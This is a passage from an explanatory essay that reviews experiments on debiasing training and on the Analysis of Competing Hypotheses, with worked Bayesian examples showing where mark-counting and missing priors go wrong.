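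The effects were medium to large, which by the usual convention means at least about half a standard deviation. In the first experiment, *Missing* and a video on the same subject both reduced three biases: confirmation bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by personality instead of circumstances, and the *bias blind spot* (the belief that one is less biased than other people). The game reduced them more than the video did, both immediately and eight weeks later. The second experiment used another game and video to target other biases, including judging probability by resemblance. Twelve weeks later, the game was better than the video at reducing only one of those biases, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do.

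### A test that students did not expect

The tests in such experiments often resemble the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) used a less predictable test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Business students at HEC Paris played *Missing* for 80 to 100 minutes. They also worked on a business case in a separate course, without knowing that it was connected to the game. The results cover 182 students who played before doing the case and 108 who had not yet played.

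The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. A motor-racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day. The possible rewards favour racing, but the evidence shows that the engine will almost certainly fail. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and another shows those at which they didn't. The first seems inconclusive by itself, and the danger becomes clear only when students compare the two.

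Of the trained students, 58.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of the untrained students. Trained students were therefore about 19 per cent less likely to make this choice, which matches the abstract on the publisher's site, although one version of the article gives the figure as 29 per cent.

The effect may also have faded. Among trained students, 57 per cent of those who had played the game up to 11 days earlier chose to race, compared with 63 per cent of those who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier. This difference wasn't significant. But the second group had only 57 students, so the 9-point gap between them and the untrained students could also be due to chance.

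Students chose their own training sessions, so they were not randomly assigned to groups. The trained students scored higher on a short test of careful thinking, either because more careful students signed up early or because the game had made them more careful. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score and for grades. It also appeared among the 50 students who played the game within a day of doing the case. Of those who played first, 50 per cent chose to race, compared with 86 per cent of those who played afterwards. Differences between the students are therefore less likely to explain the result, but random assignment would have provided better evidence.

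A more serious limit is that the game seems to have made students less inclined to argue for racing without helping them find out why it was wrong. In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the decisive evidence. Students may have thought of some of their written reasons only after deciding.

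Withdrawing from the race was both the right answer and the cautious one, so training that only made people more cautious would have produced the same result. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that this lower confidence did not account for the difference in choices, but that does not rule out caution, because a person can be confident and still avoid risks. A second case, in which the evidence favoured racing, would have been a better test of whether the training only made students cautious.

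### Professional risk analysts

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained analysts at a conference in an unnamed European country. The analysts had contributed to the government's assessment of risks such as floods and nuclear accidents. The results cover 56 analysts, at least half of all such analysts in the country, and 116 master's students. The training took about 40 minutes and included a short lecture on biases and a group exercise on the motor-racing case.

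Before and after the training, the analysts and students answered questions about how to test a hypothesis, some about national risks and some not. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups (partial eta squared 0.11, by convention a medium effect). The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to their work. After the training, analysts still gave the biased answer to more than 35 per cent of the questions on average, and students to more than 45 per cent.

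The study had no untrained group, and people took the second test soon after the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The questions were also similar to the problems in *Missing*, including the type with the cake. A lower score means that people chose better tests of a hypothesis on these questions, but the study didn't measure whether the analysts' next risk assessment was more accurate.

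People were also poor judges of their own bias. Both groups thought they were less biased than average, before and after the training, and those who thought so most strongly were neither more nor less biased than the rest. Heerma van Voss and colleagues suggest adding procedures that structure the analysis itself. The evidence matrices some intelligence analysts use are one such procedure.

### Metacognitive training for delusions

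*Metacognition* is monitoring and correcting one's own thinking. *Metacognitive training*, usually given in groups, uses exercises to show people with psychosis how hasty or overconfident judgements can go wrong. One of its targets is jumping to conclusions, which psychologists often measure with a task that uses two jars of beads.

In one kind of experiment, a person sees beads from one of two jars, one at a time, and stops when ready to say which jar it is. One jar contains 85 per cent red beads and 15 per cent blue, and the other has the opposite proportions. Many people with delusions decide after one or two beads. A single red bead has a likelihood ratio of 85 to 15 in favour of the mostly red jar, so if the jars were equally probable at the start, that jar is now 85 per cent probable. A second red bead raises this to 97 per cent. People who stop after two red beads have gathered little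 evidence, but their answer is very probably right.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Danielle Penney and colleagues found that metacognitive training reduced delusions moderately but reasoning biases only slightly. The training may therefore work partly in other ways, such as by giving people a chance to discuss troubling beliefs with others. The tests of bias may also be too imprecise to detect a real improvement. A reduction in delusions is valuable to patients either way, but it doesn't show that they now gather or weigh evidence differently.

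### How long the effects last

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or tested whether training changed their behavior in a different, realistic situation. They found only 12 suitable studies. All 12 tested whether the effects lasted, but only Sellier and colleagues' study also tested whether the training carried over to a new situation.

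Most of the studies used games or videos, and most found that the games still reduced bias at the last test, at most 12 weeks after the training. Videos were less reliable, and in several studies they did not reduce confirmation bias. In a study by Rhodes and colleagues, people who watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than they had been right after watching it. The games had a larger effect, but this group's improvement shows that taking the tests repeatedly can lower scores without any training. The change in the risk analysts' scores may therefore overstate what they gained from their session.

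Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. The meta-analysis of classroom training reached the same conclusion. Korteling and colleagues suspect that people often learn a trick for one type of task. They are right that one study of transfer is too few, but they underrate that study by treating its 19 per cent as the share of students who benefited. Trained students were 13 percentage points less likely to race, so if the training was the cause, it changed the decision of at least 13 in every 100. The review also left out studies of reasoning more generally, such as earlier work on teaching statistics, so it doesn't cover every kind of training that might last.

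### Less bias and more accuracy

A person can become less attached to a favourite theory without becoming more accurate. In the following case, though, considering an alternative improves accuracy a great deal. Suppose the restaurant owner is certain that the competitor is to blame, then considers the roadworks and decides that the two theories are equally probable. Of the 80 restaurants with a lunch-only loss, 60 have roadworks and 20 have a competitor. On the Brier score from the forecasting tournaments, where lower is better, an owner who is certain of the competitor would average 1.5 across these restaurants, and one who gives each theory 50 per cent would average 0.5.

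Now suppose the owner has already weighed the evidence correctly and gives the roadworks a probability of 75 per cent. The owner then explains how a competitor could have caused the loss, and again ends up at 50 per cent. Someone who measured only attachment to the first theory would count this as progress too, but the average Brier score worsens from 0.375 to 0.5.

The firefighter experiments can't distinguish these two cases, because nobody knew the right answer. The baseball experiment had a real outcome, and people who considered a plausible second team came closer to it than those who had explained only the Expos. But the experiment covered just one season. A better trial would use many questions with known answers. The theory people explained first would be right for some of the questions, so the trial could show whether considering alternatives makes people give up true theories as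 readily as false ones.

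## Trials of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The evidence matrices that some intelligence analysts use come from the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a structured procedure devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. Analysts fill in a table of hypotheses and evidence, then prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) recount in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that such structured techniques were optional until the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports about Iraqi weapons. A 2004 American law then made them mandatory, although hardly anyone had tested them.

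### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer describes the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999):

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that should have appeared but hasn't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark it as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each hypothesis.
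4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove items that don't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down the columns, trying to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the best.
6. Check whether the conclusion would survive if a few crucial items were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how probable every hypothesis is, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would be a reason to change the conclusion.

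Heuer thought that analysts usually pick a favourite and check whether the evidence supports it, without noticing that most of the same evidence would support its rivals too. The third step is meant to prevent this. One of his examples is whether Iraq would retaliate after American forces bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein was no help, because he might have said the same thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would have been more probable if Iraq was planning to retaliate. In Bayes' rule, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the broadcasts a ratio above 1, so the third step has analysts ask the right question.

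The second step makes analysts think about missing evidence. In 1998 American intelligence reported no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. If India was hiding its preparations well, analysts would have seen little whether or not a test was coming, so the lack of evidence hardly counted against a test. Heuer believes his procedure would have alerted them to this. It might have, but he formed that view after he knew about the tests.

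### Counting marks and multiplying likelihoods

The fifth step discards much of the information from the third. Suppose three independent items of evidence have the likelihoods in this table, and an analyst marks anything below 0.5 as inconsistent.

| Evidence | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.4 (inconsistent) | 0.5 |
| Second item | 0.4 (inconsistent) | 0.5 |
| Third item | 0.5 | 0.02 (inconsistent) |
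| Marks against | 2 | 1 |
| Likelihoods multiplied | 0.08 | 0.005 |

H2 has one mark against it and H1 has two, so the count puts H2 ahead, but multiplying the likelihoods puts H1 ahead by 16 to 1. The results differ because the count gives every mark the same weight, although the first two items favour H2 by only 1.25 to 1 each and the third favours H1 by 25 to 1.

Heuer was aware of the problem. He calls the count "only a rough ranking", allows a double mark for strong evidence, and tells analysts not to let the table dictate their conclusion. A double mark for the 0.02 would make the two hypotheses tie. He also suggests that analysts could write the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis in the cells. An analyst who multiplied those probabilities for each hypothesis would be following Bayes' rule, except for leaving out the priors.

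Adding marks would also work if each mark were the logarithm of a likelihood. In base 2, each likelihood of 0.4 counts 1.3 against a hypothesis, each 0.5 counts 1, and the 0.02 counts 5.6. The totals are 3.6 against H1 and 7.6 against H2. The difference of 4 means a ratio of 2⁴, or 16 to 1.

The count also ignores supporting evidence. Mandel and colleagues imagine five items of evidence, four of them highly consistent with hypothesis A and one highly inconsistent with it. For hypothesis B, one item is mildly consistent, one is mildly inconsistent and three are neutral. The procedure prefers B. Heuer's reason for ignoring supporting evidence is that anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject one. A single item is enough if it would be impossible under the hypothesis, as a black swan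 is impossible if all swans are white. But intelligence analysts usually deal with evidence that is only improbable under a hypothesis, so it matters how improbable it is.

Two analysts who agree about the evidence can also rank the hypotheses differently. Suppose five items count weakly against A and three count more strongly against B. Both analysts give A five single marks, but one readily uses double marks and gives B six, so A ranks higher, while the other seldom uses them and gives B three, so B ranks higher.

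The procedure also has no place for priors. The restaurant owner would mark the lunch-only loss as inconsistent with the competitor theory, which gives it a likelihood of 0.1, and consistent with roadworks, which gives it 0.6, so roadworks would rank first. But if competitors caused falls in takings twenty times as often as roadworks did, the competitor would still be more than three times as probable. The owner could add a row to the table for how common each cause is, since the second step includes background assumptions. But that row would count for only one or two marks, whether the prior odds were 2 to 1 or 2,000 to 1.

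### Trials with intelligence analysts

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Robert Folker, a sergeant in the US Air Force, compared the procedure with less formal approaches in January 2000 and found that it had a significant advantage.

In 2008 Lehner and colleagues tested whether the procedure reduces confirmation bias. They gave people evidence that at first counted against a hypothesis and later supported it, and measured how much people's confidence in their first hypothesis affected how they interpreted later evidence. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report that the procedure reduced this bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with experience, partly because the experienced people were less biased to begin with. It didn't make people more willing to switch hypotheses. But the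 experiment had only 24 participants in four groups, too few to firmly establish whether the procedure helps.

Mandel and colleagues ran a larger trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. They randomly assigned half to learn the procedure in a half-day session and then use it, and let the others work however they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common twelve features were in it. For example, the man was under 40, as were 90 per cent of the Conda and 10 per cent of the Acanda.

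The table gives the correct probabilities, assuming that the features are independent within each tribe. The last two columns show the results of two simpler methods applied to the same figures. One leaves out the sizes of the tribes, and the other counts how many facts about the man had a probability below 0.5 in each tribe.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if the tribes were equally large | Marks against |
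|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% | 5 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% | 5 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% | 5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% | 7 |

An analyst who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the sizes of the tribes would rank the least probable tribe, the Acanda, first. One who counted marks in this way would find a three-way tie and rank the second most probable tribe, the Dengo, last. The analysts chose their own marks, so they could do better or worse than this, but the task was hard to solve with the procedure.

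Mandel and colleagues measured error as the average distance between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones. It was 26 percentage points for analysts who used the procedure and 21 for those who didn't, compared with 33 for random answers. The difference could be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 points less error with the procedure to 11 points more, so a large benefit on this task is improbable, but the trial doesn't establish that the procedure did harm. Mandel and colleagues go further and conclude that the procedure can make assessments worse.

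Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, as support theory predicts for a list of several possibilities. The totals averaged 177 per cent with the procedure and 154 per cent without it.

Dhami and colleagues examined the written work of the same 50 analysts, so their results don't count as a second trial. The Conda were the first choice of 36 per cent of the analysts who used the procedure and 33 per cent of the others. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

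The written work also showed that most of the trained analysts had not followed their training. Only 5 of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as the fifth step requires, while 19 combined it with consistent evidence. The trial therefore tested what analysts do after half a day's training, rather than Heuer's rule itself. Using both kinds of evidence was better than following the rule. But only 3 of the trained analysts took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 who had no training. Trained analysts may have left this information out because the table has no obvious place for it.

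### Trials with other people

Intelligence analysts seldom receive exact percentages, so defenders of the procedure could argue that it is meant for vaguer evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested it on such evidence with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The police thought one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants had reliability grades ranging from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged".

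Participants had first translated these phrases into numbers, so Karvetski and Mandel could calculate the probabilities that Bayes' rule implied for each person. The procedure brought people no closer to those probabilities. Both groups were far too cautious. Their answers were on average 13 points from 50 per cent, when their own numbers implied 33. When the same case came up again with the labels swapped, people's answers differed by 22 points with the procedure and 18 without it, a gap between the groups that narrowly missed significance. People who used the procedure also gave some weight to worthless evidence. If they had said a claim was as likely to be false as true, it still moved their marks about a third as far as a claim they were certain of.

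This experiment measured whether people's judgements were consistent, but not whether they were right, because nobody knew if the suspects were gang members. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment they ran with Irwin, which measured accuracy and found no significant improvement. In that experiment, people who used the procedure tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent.

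*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami and colleagues, 2024) examined only the layout of the table. In the first study, 161 students and staff at a British university saw twelve items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. People who looked only at the consistent items would choose hypothesis A, while those who considered the inconsistent ones would choose B.

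| Layout | Chose A |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses in columns, as Heuer recommends | 61.8% |
| Hypotheses in rows | 39.2% |
| A paragraph of text for each hypothesis | 67.3% |

Putting the hypotheses in rows seems to have helped, possibly because people could then read all the evidence for one hypothesis before going on to the next. Heuer put the hypotheses in columns so that analysts would compare them on one item of evidence at a time, which is the right way to find a likelihood ratio. But these participants only combined marks that someone else had made, so the result doesn't show that rows are better for making the marks.

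Expert witnesses have a different reason to be biased, since one side may be paying them. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with training in legal psychology to assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. About half used Heuer's table, and the rest used the standard German method, which also requires experts to consider alternative hypotheses but is less structured.

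The six groups' average ratings of the allegation's credibility ranged from 19 to 32 on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither the method nor the employer made a significant difference. But when choosing the most important evidence, people working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, and the table didn't significantly reduce this gap.

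This was a demanding comparison because the control group was already considering alternatives. The participants had no previous training in Heuer's procedure, and the ratings showed no clear bias that the procedure could have removed. Otzipka and Volbert think it would be premature to reject the procedure outright, but say it still lacks support.

### The case for keeping the procedure

A 2024 critical review of six experiments concluded that the procedure as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgement and may reduce it, although parts of it might help. The review advised agencies against requiring the procedure or training in it. David Mandel co-wrote the review and several of the trial papers, so the review is not an independent check on those trials. But Otzipka and Volbert, who did not work with him, also found no clear benefit.

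One defence of the procedure is that it had little bias to correct in these trials. In the second study of *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets saw tables in Heuer's layout. About 66 per cent balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19 per cent relied on consistent evidence alone. In an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues, 191 law students could gather more evidence about a suspect. The students who used the procedure and those who didn't both chose more questions that might clear the suspect than might incriminate them. This could explain why the procedure made no difference, but it weakens the case for teaching it to everyone. Only 14.5 per cent of the Dutch group relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as Heuer advised, and they were the least likely to change their answer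 when the credibility of the evidence changed.

Parts of the procedure may still be useful. In the trial with British analysts, those who used it were much better at judging which of the twelve facts were informative. Their ratings correlated on average at 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. Of the 25 who used the procedure, 15 checked how their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with only one of the other analysts. But analysts who used the procedure and rated the facts well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them badly. Mandel and colleagues suspect that analysts lost the knowledge when they added up the marks. A future trial could test this by keeping the table and replacing the count with likelihoods and priors.

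Heuer also valued the table as a record of how analysts reached their conclusions, which would help colleagues find exactly where they disagreed. The record is useful for this only if analysts draw their conclusions from the table. Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of the 25 analysts gave final answers that didn't match their own tables.

The strongest argument for the procedure is that most of these trials left out its first step, which is thinking of hypotheses. Participants were given the hypotheses, but a real analyst has to come up with them, and the experiment with the car that wouldn't start showed how easily people overlook causes that aren't on a list. Mandel and colleagues reply that real problems are harder than their task, so there is no reason to expect the procedure to do better on them. This is a fair point about weighing evidence, but not about thinking of hypotheses, which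 their task didn't require. The little evidence on whether the procedure helps with that step isn't encouraging. In experiments by Kretz and colleagues with 27 junior engineers, people who used the procedure didn't consistently think of more hypotheses than people who used two other techniques.

In September 2025 an article in the CIA's journal urged analysts to replace Heuer's procedure with abductive reasoning, which means inferring an explanation from the evidence. This is close to inference to the best explanation, so it shares the "best of a bad lot" problem, in which the best explanation considered may still be false. None of the trials described here compared the two methods.

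### Correcting and averaging judgements

Mandel and colleagues made the British analysts' probabilities more accurate by adjusting them afterwards. They first made each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100 per cent. If an analyst gave the tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total was 120, so the researchers took 5 points off each. This cut the average error by 35 per cent, from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead would have cut it to 13. The researchers then averaged the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts, and the error fell to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original.

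The first adjustment keeps the hypotheses in the same order, so it can't correct an analyst's wrong ranking. It helps because the original probabilities were too high. Averaging helps because some analysts overestimate a probability that others underestimate, and these errors partly cancel, but it can't remove an error that everyone makes. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts, and giving more weight to those whose probabilities had been more consistent didn't improve the result.

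These gains look less impressive beside some very simple answers. Giving each tribe 25 per cent, without using any of the information, would have produced an error of about 13 points, which is lower than the average analyst's after the first adjustment. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population, without using the twelve facts, would have produced an error of about 10, almost as low as when all 50 analysts' answers were averaged. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, because the average of many random answers is close to 25 per cent for each tribe. But the analysts' average did contain some knowledge, since it ranked the tribes more accurately as more analysts were included, which didn't happen with random answers.

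Two other results come from real forecasts. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that American analysts were more accurate in an internal prediction market, where they could see their colleagues' combined forecast, than when they answered the same questions in the usual way. Mandel has advised some scepticism about that comparison. Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied strategic forecasts and found that analysts had been too cautious, and that moving their probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent removed much of the error. The same adjustment would make overconfident forecasts worse, so an agency needs to compare its past forecasts with the outcomes to learn which way to adjust new ones.
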